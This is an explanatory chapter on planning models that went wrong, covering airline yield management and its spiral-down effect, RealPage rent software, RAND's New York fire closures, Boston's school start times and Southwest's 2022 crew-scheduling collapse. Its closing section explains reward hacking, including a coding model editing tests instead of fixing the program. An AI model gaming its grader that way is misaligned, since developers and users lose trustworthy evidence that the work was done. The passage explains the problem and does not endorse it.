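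Blackhurst and Gordon (2021), in *Supply Chain Resilience vs. Efficiency*, argue that technology can make supply chains both cheaper and safer. Warehouse robots don't fall ill, and better data can reveal a shortage sooner. During the pandemic, Procter & Gamble learned from a device in some customers' homes that people were using their extra detergent, not hoarding it, so it knew the higher demand was real. Early warning is valuable if somebody has a spare part or machine to send, but otherwise it mostly gives a firm more time to compete with everybody else for the same supplies.

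### What firms had changed by 2026

American firms were holding more stock relative to sales even before the pandemic. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, says the ratio had been rising since 2010 and was back at its 2000 level. This doesn't necessarily mean firms had more slack. The Minneapolis Fed's *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)* links the rise to imports from China, for which manufacturers kept more stock because shipping was slow and erratic. A factory whose parts spend a month at sea can own far more stock than one with a supplier next door and still have less protection.

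Japanese carmakers had made more deliberate changes. Huxiu describes how they had mapped their suppliers, built up stocks of key chips and spread production across more countries. On 28 July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, tested these preparations. Toyota found no major structural damage at its three main plants there, but it postponed their reopening several times while engineers recalibrated equipment and suppliers recovered. The stoppages spread to a Toyota plant more than 600 kilometres away. Nissan, which had first announced that production would continue as normal, stopped some lines two days later for lack of parts.

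Three days after the earthquake, Avto-magazin's *Ne le Lexus in Toyota, proizvodnjo ustavljajo tudi ostale japonske znamke* (2026) reported that the lost output could exceed 10,000 vehicles. Avto-magazin's *Situacija na Japonskem se počasi stabilizira* (2026) reported that most carmakers had restarted after little more than a week, but that supply problems were still holding Honda back. After the Kobe earthquake of 1995, Toyota alone lost production of about 20,000 vehicles, although only 13 supplier sites were damaged. The smaller loss in 2026 is only weak evidence that the preparations helped, because the two earthquakes hit different places and different factories.

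Nexperia's customers may end up with two separate sources of chips. By August 2026, Nexperia's Chinese business had found local wafer suppliers and said it had shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months. Li (2026), in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*, expects the Chinese and European operations to grow further apart. A second source provides useful slack only if politics doesn't limit each carmaker to one of the two.

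Meanwhile, demand from AI data centres was causing another shortage of car chips. In November 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive said that the company was "totally oversubscribed" and the car industry was suffering badly, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). Some competitors had moved capacity away from the simple chips that cars use, and investment in those chips had lagged for years. STMicroelectronics said that owning factories gave it some protection. Six months' stock can supply a carmaker while a damaged factory is repaired, but it only postpones the problem if chipmakers have found more profitable customers.

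## Yield management and forecasts distorted by their own decisions

An unsold airline seat is worthless after takeoff, so the airline earns more by selling it cheaply than by leaving it empty, unless the cheap ticket replaces an expensive one. Yield management, also called revenue management, means varying prices and availability to earn the most from fixed capacity such as airline seats. It has made airlines a great deal of money. Its weakness is that it forecasts demand from past sales, which depend partly on what the airline chose to offer.

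### How many seats to hold back

In the early 1970s BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, began selling cheaper tickets to people who booked at least 21 days ahead. Business travellers tend to book late and pay more. Selling too many cheap seats left no room for them, and selling too few left seats empty. According to McGill and van Ryzin's *Revenue Management*, a survey of the field's first forty years, no fixed percentage of cheap seats worked for every flight.

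In 1972 Littlewood, who worked at BOAC, proposed a rule for two fares. Suppose the low fare is £100, the high fare is £400, and low-fare customers book first. The airline can sell the next seat now for £100 or keep it for someone who may pay £400 later. If the chance of selling it later is *p*, keeping it is worth £400 × *p* on average. That is more than £100 as long as *p* is above a quarter. The airline should therefore protect seats for the high fare until

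chance of selling one more at the high fare = low fare / high fare.

For example, suppose high-fare demand is normally distributed, with an average of 40 passengers and a standard deviation of 15.

| Protected seat | Chance of selling it at £400 | Average value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 30th | 75% | £300 |
| 40th | 50% | £200 |
| 50th | 25% | £100 |
| 60th | 9% | £36 |

The airline should protect 50 seats, although it expects to sell only 40 of them. This is the newspaper seller's problem from the previous section. Being one seat short costs £300 and having one too many costs £100, so the airline wants a 75 per cent chance of having enough.

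Real systems handle many fares and connecting flights, where one cheap ticket to Chicago may block a more lucrative trip through Chicago to Tokyo. McGill and van Ryzin mention reservation systems that handled 5,000 requests a second. No system could value each request from scratch at that speed, so airlines computed limits in advance and checked only whether a fare was still open. They could also reasonably maximise average revenue and ignore risk, because they made such decisions millions of times a year.

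The approximations worked well. Barry Smith, John Leimkuhler and Ross Darrow, who worked on American Airlines' system, reported in 1992 that yield management had brought the airline an estimated $1.4 billion over three years, and they expected it to keep earning more than $500 million a year. The estimate was the company's own and included the gains from overbooking. But by 1999 most of the world's major airlines used some form of the method, and McGill and van Ryzin describe the return on their investment as "excellent".

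### How a forecast can spiral down

Littlewood's rule assumes that some customers want the high fare and others the low one. Many customers would pay the high fare but buy the low one if it is available. An airline that ignores this can make poor decisions even if it starts with a correct forecast.

An example is a plane with 110 seats and the same 100 customers every week. The first 40 to book are holidaymakers who will pay only £100. The next 40 are flexible customers who will pay £400 if they have to. The last 20 need an unrestricted ticket and always buy at £400. The airline earns the most, £28,000, by selling 40 tickets at £100 and then closing the low fare.

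The airline knows that 60 people are willing to pay £400, so it protects 60 seats and offers the other 50 at £100. The holidaymakers buy 40 of these and flexible customers take the remaining 10. The airline then sells only 50 tickets at £400 and concludes that high-fare demand has fallen to 50. Since demand in this example doesn't vary, the airline follows Littlewood's rule by protecting 50 seats next time.

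| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at £100 | Sold at £400 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 50 | £25,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 40 | £22,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 30 | £19,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 80 | 20 | £16,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 20 | £16,000 |

By flight 5 the airline is earning £12,000 less than it could, but its forecast of 20 high-fare ticket sales is exactly right. The forecast for each of the first four flights was 10 tickets too high, so someone who checked only its accuracy would think the system had improved. These records are accurate throughout, unlike the false harvest reports.

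Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analysed a mathematical model of this process in which an airline repeatedly runs the same flight with two fares. For each flight, the airline sets the number of protected seats by Littlewood's rule, records some measure of high-fare demand and updates its forecast. The key assumption is that recorded demand depends on how many seats the airline protected, while the airline's own model treats the two as unrelated.

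The paper gives conditions under which the spiral occurs, but it doesn't prove that every airline with flexible customers must suffer one. In an earlier summary under the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) describe their theorems as showing when the protection levels converge, in many cases downward. The rule is correct if there are no flexible customers, low-fare customers book first and the airline can count everyone who wants the high fare. Counting the people turned away from a full plane doesn't solve the problem by itself, because flexible customers who bought low-fare tickets still aren't counted as high-fare demand.

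One of their examples has 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 low-fare customers arrive first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who want the high fare. The best plan protects 95 seats for the high fare. An airline that overlooks the flexible group, and counts half of it as low-fare customers and half as high-fare, would protect 70. On a rough calculation, that mistake costs about 6 per cent of revenue. If the airline then keeps updating its forecast from sales, the number of protected seats falls towards zero over 2,000 simulated flights, and the loss grows to about a quarter of revenue. The airline would have done better to keep its original, wrong forecast. An AI system trained on data that its own decisions have influenced can have the same problem.

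All this is theory and simulation. Kleywegt and colleagues say some practitioners knew of the effect, but don't measure what it cost any real airline. American's large gains suggest it was not usually ruinous.

### Models of what customers choose

The obvious fix is to allow for customers who buy a more expensive ticket when the cheap fare closes. A student thesis, *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), simulated a standard seat-allocation rule with this correction and found that it weakened the spiral but didn't end it. Eijken also points out that preventing the spiral is the wrong goal in itself, because an airline that never changed its protection levels would avoid the spiral but might still earn very little.

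A more thorough approach is to model what each customer buys given the fares on offer. The usual choice is the multinomial logit model, which gives every open fare *j* a weight *w*ⱼ for its attractiveness, and gives buying nothing a weight *w*₀. Then

chance of choosing fare *j* = *w*ⱼ / (*w*₀ + sum of the weights of all open fares).

When the airline closes a fare, that fare's weight drops out of the sum and the others become more likely to be chosen. The forecast therefore changes with the airline's decision, as it should.

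But the model requires the ratio of bookings between any two fares to stay the same whatever else is on sale. *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model*, by Cao, Kleywegt and Wang, shows real bookings that break this rule. On one flight with eight fare classes, the cheapest, class 8, took more than 60 per cent of bookings, and class 7 sold less than the more expensive class 6. When the airline closed class 8, class 7 became the cheapest and took more than 60 per cent of bookings, far more than class 6. Many customers apparently buy whichever fare is cheapest.

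Cao and colleagues use a model that gives each fare a higher weight when it is the cheapest one open. They prove that the airline then needs to consider only the sets made up of the most expensive class alone, the two most expensive, and so on up to all the classes. With eight classes, that leaves eight of the 255 possible sets. This lets them approximate the problem for a whole network with a small linear programme.

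Even a good choice model needs informative data. From flight 4 onwards in the example above, every flexible customer buys a £100 ticket, so the sales records would look the same if all 80 buyers were holidaymakers. No statistical method can distinguish the two groups using those records alone. The airline would have to close the low fare early on a few flights and see who still bought. Those experiments may lose money, which is presumably one reason to avoid them, but a few such flights are cheap compared with losing £12,000 on every flight indefinitely.

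### Overbooking and flight 3411

Airlines also sell more tickets than they have seats, because some passengers don't turn up. McGill and van Ryzin note that before 1972 almost all quantitative research on reservations concerned this problem. The airline gains a fare from each extra ticket, but it may have to bump someone, which means refusing a seat to a person who holds a ticket. It should keep selling until

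fare = cost of bumping a passenger × chance that one more passenger turns up and finds no seat.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, non-refundable tickets cost $200, and each passenger independently has a 90 per cent chance of turning up.

| Cost of bumping one passenger | Tickets to sell | Chance of bumping someone |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 111 | 44% |
| $800 | 109 | 23% |
| $10,000 | 105 | 2% |

The overbooking calculation is easy once the airline knows what bumping a passenger costs. On 9 April 2017, airport security officers dragged David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, off United Express flight 3411 from Chicago to Louisville, injuring him. Other passengers filmed it, and the video spread around the world.

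A United spokesman told *USA Today* that all 70 seats were full but the flight was not overbooked. United had at first described it as overbooked, and people often cite the case as a failure of overbooking. United wanted four of the seats for crew members who had to work on another flight from Louisville. It offered up to $800 for volunteers, found none, and picked four passengers to remove.

The formula above didn't cause the incident, because the airline had not sold too many tickets, but the decision involved the same cost. American rules then capped compensation for bumping someone involuntarily at $1,350, so offering volunteers more than that looked like a waste of money. That figure didn't account for what happens when a seated passenger refuses to leave.

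Airlines knew that bumping passengers could cost more than the compensation. McGill and van Ryzin had listed loss of goodwill among the costs in 1999. But thousands of bumped passengers grumble and take the next flight, so the average cost in past cases would be small. That average would leave out a terrible case that had not yet happened, even though one such case can cost more than all the others together.

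United later allowed its staff to offer volunteers up to $10,000 and promised not to make seated passengers give up their places except for safety or security. Few people would hold out for close to $10,000, so the average cost of finding a volunteer rises much less than the limit. Raising the offer until somebody accepts also lets the airline find out what a seat is worth to the passengers on that flight, which it can't learn from a table of average costs.

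### Rent-setting software

The spiral-down effect mainly harms the airline that made the mistake. Pricing software can also benefit the firms that use it while harming their customers.

From the early 2000s, software companies adapted yield management to rented flats. The largest supplier in the United States is RealPage, a Texas company whose products include YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. According to RealPage, landlords used its software for about 10 per cent of all rented homes in American metropolitan areas. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) puts the share among blocks of flats at nearly one in four.

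The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises the allegations that competing landlords gave RealPage private data, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy, and that the software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. Rules called "guardrails" allegedly overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. Landlords also allegedly discussed pricing at meetings that RealPage hosted.

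A landlord who raises rents alone risks losing tenants to cheaper buildings nearby. If all the landlords raise rents together, tenants have fewer cheaper buildings to move to. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) estimates that a typical building loses about 4.8 per cent of its tenants when it alone raises its rent by 1 per cent, but only about 1.9 per cent when every building does so.

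Suppose a landlord lets 100 flats at $2,000 a month each, and each let flat costs $1,400 a month. The monthly profit is $60,000. If only this landlord raises the rent by $20, profit falls to about $59,000, but if every landlord does, it rises to about $60,800. The right rent therefore depends on whether the software maximises each landlord's profit separately or all the landlords' profits together.

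The second objective could have arisen without anyone choosing it. If landlords follow the same software's recommendations for most buildings in an area, rents rise together and few tenants leave. A program trained on those records could estimate that higher rents drive few tenants away, and recommend another rise. This would be a spiral like the airline's, but upward and profitable. Whether this happened at RealPage is unknown. It is possible in theory, since pricing programs have drifted into collusive prices in several simulations, including a 2015 one by the three researchers who wrote the spiral-down paper.

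RealPage denies that its software fixes rents. In a June 2024 statement, it complained of "false and misleading claims" and said its products made rental housing healthier and more efficient (RealPage, 2024). According to Multifamily Dive, the company said that landlords were always free to reject its recommendations and accepted fewer than half of them for new leases. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., claimed that landlords followed the recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time. The two figures may measure different things, since a landlord who changes a suggested rent of $2,000 to $1,990 has rejected the recommendation but still based the rent on it.

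*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence on rents, from a study of buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Some of its findings support RealPage. During the recession of 2008–10, buildings whose managers used pricing software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than similar buildings, whereas a scheme that only held rents up would have raised both. In the recovery of 2014–16, the same buildings had higher rents and more empty flats, which is consistent with either quicker reactions to the market or coordination.

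Two further tests point towards coordination. Users of the software charged more and had more empty flats where more of their neighbours used the same product, while the spread of the rival product made no significant difference. Better information alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Shared rises in costs could also explain the pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. Before RealPage bought its main rival in 2017, rents were more consistent with users of the same software maximising their joint profit than with each maximising its own. After the merger, the test for coordination across all users was inconclusive.

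They estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million homes. That comes to about $1.3 billion a year, though the paper gives $1.5 billion. They never saw the algorithm, and they note that they tested whether rents look coordinated, not whether anyone coordinated them. Their data end before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020. The White House study took its figures for tenants' sensitivity to rent from an earlier version of the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

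The effect might be smaller than people expect, or not collusion at all. A PYMNTS article argues that when most flats are full, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to neighbouring buildings, because those buildings have no room for them. Each landlord can then charge a high rent without help, so coordination adds little. Pooled data can also change rents even when every landlord competes, and *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate this effect of better information from collusion. On present evidence, some coordination before 2018 seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

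The courts haven't settled the question either. In the main private lawsuit, the court declined to treat the arrangement as ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons, including that landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not handed all their decisions to the software. The court would therefore have had to weigh the arrangement's actual effects on competition.

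The parties settled before it came to that. In October 2026 the court approved payments of nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny wrongdoing. Other cases are still open. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a ruling that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C., can still seek fines and court orders but can't claim damages on behalf of their residents. The Washington, D.C., case was due for trial in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

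In May 2026 a judge approved RealPage's settlement with the federal government, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases. Any limit on rent cuts must apply equally to rent rises, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. These terms should make coordination harder. But the terms listed by the Justice Department restrict only the software's data and features, and don't specify whose profit it should maximise.

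## Planning models that left out part of the problem

An omission from a planning model is harder to notice than a bad demand forecast, because the calculation runs just as smoothly without the missing part. New York's fire department, Boston's schools and Southwest Airlines all used models that did roughly what their designers intended, but got into serious trouble over things the designers had left out.

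### New York's fire companies

In January 1968 analysts from the RAND Corporation, a military think tank, began working for New York's fire department. Alarms had risen from 116,000 to 227,000 a year since 1963, while firefighting resources had hardly changed. Some companies, each the crew of one engine or ladder truck, went out more than 8,000 times a year. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes how the team slept in firehouses, sat with dispatchers and spent months cleaning up the department's punch cards. Kolesar was on the team, so this is a participant's account.

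The team's most useful result was a simple formula. If *n* companies are free to respond in an area *A*, each covers about *A*/*n* of it, and the distance across a patch of land grows with the square root of its size. Having four times as many free companies therefore halves the average trip. With *C* companies stationed in the area and *U* of them out on other calls,

average travel time = *k* × √(*A*/(*C* − *U*)),

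where *k* depends mainly on the engines' speed.

Two hypothetical districts each cover 4 square miles and have similar buildings. Fire engines average 20 miles an hour, and the average trip is half the square root of the area per available company, as it would be if the companies were scattered at random.

| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stationed there | 12 | 4 |
| Companies out on other calls | 3 | 0 |
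| Average travel time | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Average travel time with one company fewer | 64 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Fires a day | 10 | 1 |
| Extra waiting a day, added over all fires | 36 seconds | 14 seconds |

RAND sorted areas of the city into seven classes of fire hazard and looked for those where companies arrived sooner than usual for their class. A 2012 article on the website of UFOA, a fire officers' union, quotes the modellers as saying that a company could close there "and still leave response time as good as or better than" in similar areas. By that test, the busy district should lose the company, because help would still reach its fires 26 seconds sooner than in the quiet district. Minimising total waiting time would instead mean taking the company from the quiet district. In 1976, after the city had already made several rounds of cuts, Kenneth Rider of the RAND team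 published a model that let fire chiefs choose a compromise between the two aims.

Neither aim covers what happens after the engine arrives. The urban epidemiologists Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, point out that RAND measured how long engines took to reach the alarm box. Firefighters might need another two to ten minutes to get water on the fire, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a one-family house. A fire that gets out of hand can also spread next door and tie up companies needed at other fires.

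The team knew that response time was a proxy for lives and homes saved. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discussed the use of such proxies. According to Wallace and Wallace, Ignall proposed in a 1972 or 1973 memo that travel distance be compared with property damage to find out what a minute of response time was worth. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) reported initial findings on distance and damage. It used data on 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970, all of which happened before the first RAND-guided closures.

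The Wallaces also criticise RAND's travel-time data, which came from about 2,000 trips by 15 units. Eleven of the units were in Lower Manhattan, and none was an engine. But Green and Kolesar say that data from other cities later supported the travel-time model, so its predictions were probably about right despite the limited sample. The larger problem was that nobody had worked out how changes in travel time would affect the number of homes or lives lost.

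### Who chose the closures

In November 1972, New York City disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others (Ignall et al., *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, 1975). It also reduced the number of companies it first sent to alarms that seemed less serious. In 1974, during a city budget crisis, the mayor's office asked for more closings. According to Green and Kolesar, the city had closed 24 fire company locations by 1978 and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies.

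The journalist Joe Flood made these closures famous in his book *The Fires* (2010). He argues that John O'Hagan, the fire chief, had too much faith in rational management and used RAND's models to justify closing stations in neighbourhoods that were burning down. *The Fires Next Time*, a review in New Politics, highlights what may be the book's most important claim, that RAND redesigned the models on O'Hagan's instructions to compare companies in poor areas only with one another. On this account, the least busy companies were in comfortable parts of Queens and Staten Island and in city councillors' own neighbourhoods, where closures would have been awkward. If that is right, the closures in poor areas followed from a political constraint built into the models.

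Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, a relative of the chief, rejects this account in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*. She objects that Flood cites no internal document showing how the decisions were made, and says RAND "was not in the room". RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes the city's changes as "based partially on this analysis". Green and Kolesar go further, calling the models influential and saying that the analysis helped the city defeat lawsuits over the closures. They also concede that some of the other considerations were "overtly political".

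The city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock, although fires and false alarms peaked in the evening. As an alternative, RAND's analysts drew up several plans to match staffing to demand, but the firefighters' union defeated them all. Politicians and unions therefore seem to have decided how much to cut and which options to rule out, and the models then strongly influenced which companies closed.

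### Whether the closures burned the Bronx

In its summary of Flood's *The Fires*, Penguin Random House blames the withdrawal of fire protection for displacing more than 600,000 people, "all based on RAND's computer modeling systems". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong.

Some of the figures are wrong. The New Politics review repeats Flood's claim that one Bronx neighbourhood had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Wolfe checked the census and found that 836 was the number of homes, which had grown to 1,009 by 1980. Wolfe also reports that civilian fire deaths in the city peaked at 310 in 1970, before the closures, and were 245 in 1975 and 289 in 1976. But the city was losing residents, so the death rate in 1976 was about the same as in 1970.

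The Bronx lost around 100,000 homes between 1970 and 1981. The historian Bench Ansfield blames landlords who burned their own buildings to collect the insurance. In 1968 Congress authorised FAIR plans, which insured owners whom private companies had turned away, often for more than the building would sell for. In *The Bronx Is Burning*, Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025) compared neighbourhoods that private insurers had abandoned with other neighbourhoods in the same city, in states with and without early FAIR plans. They estimate that, across 26 cities, the plans caused affected neighbourhoods to lose about 30 per cent of their 1950 housing stock. This figure is an average, so it doesn't show how much of the Bronx's loss was due to the plans.

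Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of Ansfield's book, reports that public housing hardly burned, and neither did the thousands of private homes that the city took over for unpaid taxes in the late 1970s. Public housing is usually sturdier than a tenement, but many of the private homes were presumably ordinary old buildings, served by the same fire companies as their neighbours. After the city took them over, no landlord could profit from a fire. This comparison is more telling but still imperfect, because fires were already declining by then.

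Flood thinks arson explains only a small minority of the fires. Even if he is wrong, slower or smaller responses could have let some fires, deliberate or not, destroy buildings. Nobody seems to have separated that effect from the other causes. The cuts probably did some harm, but they are unlikely to have been the main reason the Bronx burned.

The modellers have never accepted the Wallaces' case. When the Wallaces questioned the whole profession's competence in *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), Chaiken and colleagues opened their reply, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, by complaining that the article under attack barely mentioned New York. Three decades later, Kolesar was still drawing lessons from the project's "high impact" in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation* (2012). The best defence is that the city was going to cut anyway and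 RAND helped it find the cuts that did least damage. By Wolfe's figures, the department lost 19 per cent of its staff in the fiscal crisis but only 7 per cent of its companies. This is a fair argument, but it still measures damage by the increase in travel time.

The New York police could find an omission in RAND's Patrol Car Allocation Model because they could measure the delays it predicted. The model did not explicitly allow for calls that needed more than one car, although over 30 per cent of the city's calls did. A rough adjustment can make up for this when there are plenty of cars, but after the city cut the force in the late 1970s, real delays were much longer than the model's estimates. The police asked Kolesar for a revision, and Linda Green then built a model that included the extra cars. The fire-siting models predicted travel times, so even perfect predictions would not have shown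 how many more buildings burned.

### Boston's school timetable

School buses are cheaper if schools start at different times. Suppose a high school and two other schools need 20 buses each. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 60 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same 20 buses can serve all three. To then move the high school from 7:30 to 8:30, the district must move another school to 7:30 or pay for 20 more buses.

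Boston's school district ran more than 600 buses, which covered 45,000 miles a day, according to K-12 Dive. In 2017 it began using a routing algorithm from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The algorithm assigns pupils to stops, joins the stops into routes and matches buses to routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, by the team and district staff, reports that the algorithm cut the fleet by 7 per cent that summer. That saved about $5 million a year.

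The team then tackled start times. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, by Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, treats choosing them as a problem of weighing transport costs against competing objectives. Doctors recommend later starts for teenagers, and parents of small children don't want their children coming home in the dark. The district chose a timetable for autumn 2018 that would raise the share of secondary pupils starting at 8:00 or later from about a quarter to more than nine tenths. The district expected to save several million dollars more and spend the money in classrooms. The School Committee unanimously approved the policy behind the timetable in December 2017.

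When the district published each school's new time the next day, parents were furious. About 85 per cent of schools would change their hours, and many primary schools would start at 7:15 or 7:30 and finish in the early afternoon. Parents who had arranged jobs and childcare around the old times would have to rearrange them, and those who couldn't change their shifts would have to pay someone to look after their children. Thousands signed a petition, and the superintendent withdrew the timetable just over two weeks after announcing it.

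A planner could include disruption in the objective by adding a penalty for each minute that a pupil's start time moves. With a large penalty, the best plan would leave most schools alone. The district's plan moved nearly all of them, so it evidently gave disruption far less weight, if any, than parents would have chosen. Setting that weight is hard, because an hour's change may be trivial for one family and cause a parent in another to lose a job.

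Joi Ito of MIT and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union defended the algorithm in the *Boston Globe*, arguing that it had done what officials asked. Supporters also pointed out that the old timetable was unfair because it tended to give better-off neighbourhoods the most convenient times. The families with the most to lose from a fairer timetable may have been the best at organising against it. But parents on fixed shifts had good reason to object too, and the plan offered them nothing in return.

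The operations research profession counts the project as a success. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* calls it a "blueprint" for operations research in public policy, and says that a company Bertsimas started was in talks with almost 30 districts. That judgement is reasonable for the bus routes, which Boston kept using, since few people object to the same service with fewer buses. The researchers' later work for the district was more modest. *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, by Bertsimas and Delarue, reports that the district used a simplified algorithm in 2021 to compare the costs of several ways of assigning pupils to schools for the summer.

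### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Just before Christmas 2022, a severe winter storm hit Denver and Chicago, home to two of Southwest Airlines' most important airports. Other large US airlines cancelled many flights and recovered within days. Southwest's disruption got worse after the weather improved, and on 26 December it cancelled about 70 per cent of its flights. By the end of the month it had cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers.

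When an airline cancels a flight, it has to reassign the crew and find another crew for the flights they would have worked next. Crew-recovery software typically lists sequences of flights that each crew could legally fly, given its working hours and required rest. Each sequence has to start at the crew's actual location. The software then chooses among the sequences so that every flight has a crew at the lowest total cost.

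Southwest often didn't know where its crews were, so an assignment that was optimal according to its records could be useless, for example if it gave a flight from Baltimore to a pilot who was stuck in Denver. Pilots and flight attendants whose plans had changed had to phone in, and some waited on hold for hours.

The software also assumed that there would be time to use its answers. Andrew Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the software was designed to fix current and future problems. With so many late cancellations, it fell behind and was still working on schedules for flights that should already have left.

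Suppose cancellations leave 120 crews an hour without a valid assignment, and the software and human schedulers together can reassign only 100 an hour. After ten hours, 200 crews are waiting, and the last of them will wait two hours for a new assignment. By then some of their flights will have been cancelled, which adds more crews to the queue. A faster program would help, but once the backlog is growing, the surest remedy is to stop adding to it. Southwest eventually did this by flying only about a third of its schedule for several days while it moved crews and aircraft into place. It returned to nearly normal service on 30 December.

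Southwest's managers said the software had worked as designed, and had the supplier upgrade it to handle past cancellations. They also blamed a lack of de-icing equipment and other winter preparations. The pilots' union replied that it had been warning about the scheduling systems for years. These explanations are compatible. The storm started the trouble but doesn't explain why Southwest took so much longer to recover than its competitors. Southwest's network probably contributed, because its aircraft and crews flew from city to city instead of returning regularly to a hub, where spare crews are easier to find.

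The breakdown cost Southwest about $800 million before tax in that quarter alone. In December 2023 the Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty, by far its largest for breaking consumer-protection rules, though most of it was compensation for passengers. The department penalised Southwest for failing to help passengers, keep them informed and refund them promptly, not for using poor software. In December 2025 it waived the last $11 million of the $35 million due in cash because Southwest had invested in improving its operations.

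### Ackoff's critique

Russell Ackoff, who had co-written one of the first textbooks on operations research, declared in 1979 that the field's future was past. He argued that managers face what he called "messes", systems of problems that affect one another and keep changing, rather than separate problems with clear edges. An analyst takes one problem out of the mess, builds a model of it and finds the best solution to the model. That is the best solution to the real problem only if the model leaves out nothing that matters. Even then, solving each problem separately may not improve the mess as a whole.

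New York in the 1970s fits this description well. Fire damage depended on insurance rules, landlords' finances, union contracts, the city budget and the location of fire engines. RAND's analysts could calculate only the effect of engine location with any precision. Green and Kolesar probably didn't mean to support Ackoff, but they give him some further support by admitting that many of the problems that most intrigued the team were minor, and that the department's big decisions rested on much simpler models. But the academics on the team needed publications, and they needed mathematics to get into journals. One referee complained that the team's paper on moving fire companies, which later won a prize, contained "not a single lemma or theorem", and *Management Science* rejected it.

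Defenders of the field replied that many useful problems have clear boundaries, such as blending petrol or cutting metal. American Airlines made a fortune from yield management in the decade or so after Ackoff dismissed the field. Ackoff's argument is also a little too strong, since every decision leaves something out, including decisions managers make without a model. A rough model can still be better than guesswork if its users check what it omits.

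Others accepted much of the diagnosis. In *Implementation*, the last chapter of their 1981 textbook, Richard Larson and Amedeo Odoni warn students about the difficulty of "defining performance measures, prespecifying all constraints, identifying all decision makers". Larson had worked on RAND's police project in New York. In Britain, researchers such as Peter Checkland and Jonathan Rosenhead developed methods, often called soft operations research, in which the people involved first work out together what the problem is. American journals published much less about these methods, partly because it is hard to test whether such a workshop led to a better decision.

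Ackoff wanted everyone affected by a plan to help design it. In Boston, that would probably have revealed the childcare problem sooner. It would not have made the families agree, because with a limited number of buses, some schools have to start early.

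## Target gaming by AI systems

Southwest's scheduling software had gaps in its model but no tendency to exploit them. AI developers have a harder problem because they train their systems by reinforcing whatever scores well, and exploiting a gap in the scoring is often the easiest way to get a high score.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, or another model that judges an essay. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and reward hacking means scoring well without doing what they want. A coding model that edits the tests instead of fixing the program does much the same as the English ambulance trusts that recorded nine-minute responses as taking under eight minutes.

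### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal.

| Variant | Why the link breaks | Planning case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks lucky errors | Optimised share portfolios did worse than the past data suggested |
| Extremal | The usual relationship doesn't hold at extreme values | More meat usually means healthier herds, but Ryazan raised its deliveries partly by taking young cattle that farms needed later |
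| Causal | The planner's own action changes the relationship | An airline sold more cheap seats, so it sold fewer expensive ones and concluded that demand had fallen |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the proxy | Soviet mills made thick tubes because the plan counted tons |

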